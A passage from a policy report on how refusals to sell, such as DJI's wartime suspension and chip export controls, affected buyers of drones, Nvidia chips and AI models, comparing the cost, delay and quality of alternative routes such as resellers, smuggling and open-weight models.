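Ukrainian charities, soldiers' families and government fundraisers bought DJI drones from shops and wholesalers elsewhere in Europe and drove them into Ukraine. Russia got many of its drones from small Chinese trading companies, and the Wall Street Journal traced others through the United Arab Emirates. In March 2023, the New York Times used Russian customs data to show that China had shipped more than $12 million worth of drones and parts to Russia since the invasion. DJI was the most common brand. At $2,200 each, $12 million would buy about 5,500 drones. The customs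 data would have missed any drones that volunteers carried in their luggage.

Ukraine probably used even more. Its prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said in autumn 2023 that the country was buying about 60% of the world's output of Mavic drones. RUSI estimated that year that Ukraine was losing around 10,000 drones of all types a month. Ukrainian units could hardly have kept using up DJI drones so quickly if the company's suspension had made them hard to get.

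DJI's suspension may have raised prices, since buyers had to pay a foreign retailer or a middleman. But the war also greatly increased demand, and there are few reliable figures for what soldiers paid, so it's hard to say how much of any increase DJI caused. A reseller's markup of 20%, for example, would have added $440 to the price of a Mavic 3, which is a burden for a volunteer but little for an army whose artillery shells cost thousands of dollars each.

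Refusing to sell to both sides also affected them unequally. In the first half of 2023, Chinese companies sent just over $200,000 worth of drones directly to Ukraine and at least $14.5 million worth to Russia, according to the New York Times. Ukraine made up the difference through European middlemen. A company that refuses to supply both an invader and its victim can make its products harder to get for whichever side has fewer willing resellers.

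The Chinese government had a more noticeable effect than DJI. A government can inspect shipments and punish small traders that DJI may not know about. China introduced export controls on some drones and components in September 2023, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that autumn that the rules had complicated deliveries and left thermal cameras in short supply. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that China had cut off sales of DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still buy them. China denied supplying weapons to either side.

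DJI also had some control over drones it had already sold. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked it to block the ones Russia was using. DJI replied that it could program a no-fly zone covering Ukraine, but this would ground Ukrainian drones too and would not work on every aircraft. Programmers in Russia have since distributed altered software that removes DJI's flight restrictions. A company that sells a finished device can lose even this limited control once users have a reason to remove the restrictions.

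### What exclusion cost the buyers

The table compares what each route cost an excluded buyer, relative to buying or downloading the product with permission.

| Product and route | Money | Delay | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, by free download | Nothing | None | The same model |
| A closed AI model, replaced by an open-weight one | No licence fee, but the buyer needs its own chips | About three months, and probably longer on unfamiliar tasks | Slightly weaker than the newest models |
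| Nvidia chips, through smugglers | Often 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price | Varies with the broker | The same chip, without normal support |
| Nvidia chips, rented abroad | Probably close to the normal rental price | Little before November 2026, but probably slower training since | The same chip, but the owner can end the lease |
| DJI drones, through resellers | A markup of unknown size | Probably days or weeks | The same drone, sometimes with altered software |

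The estimate of the smuggling premium comes from Epoch, and the markup varied considerably between deals. In one, chips worth $180 million at the maker's price sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. In another, chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, more than double the maker's price.

By raising prices, chip controls can slow the companies that build China's best models while barely affecting an army that only wants to use one, because the army needs far fewer chips. At 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, a developer with $1 billion to spend gets only half to two thirds as many chips, which could delay a large training run by months. A military laboratory that needs a single $30,000 chip to run a model like ChatBIT would pay at most $30,000 extra.
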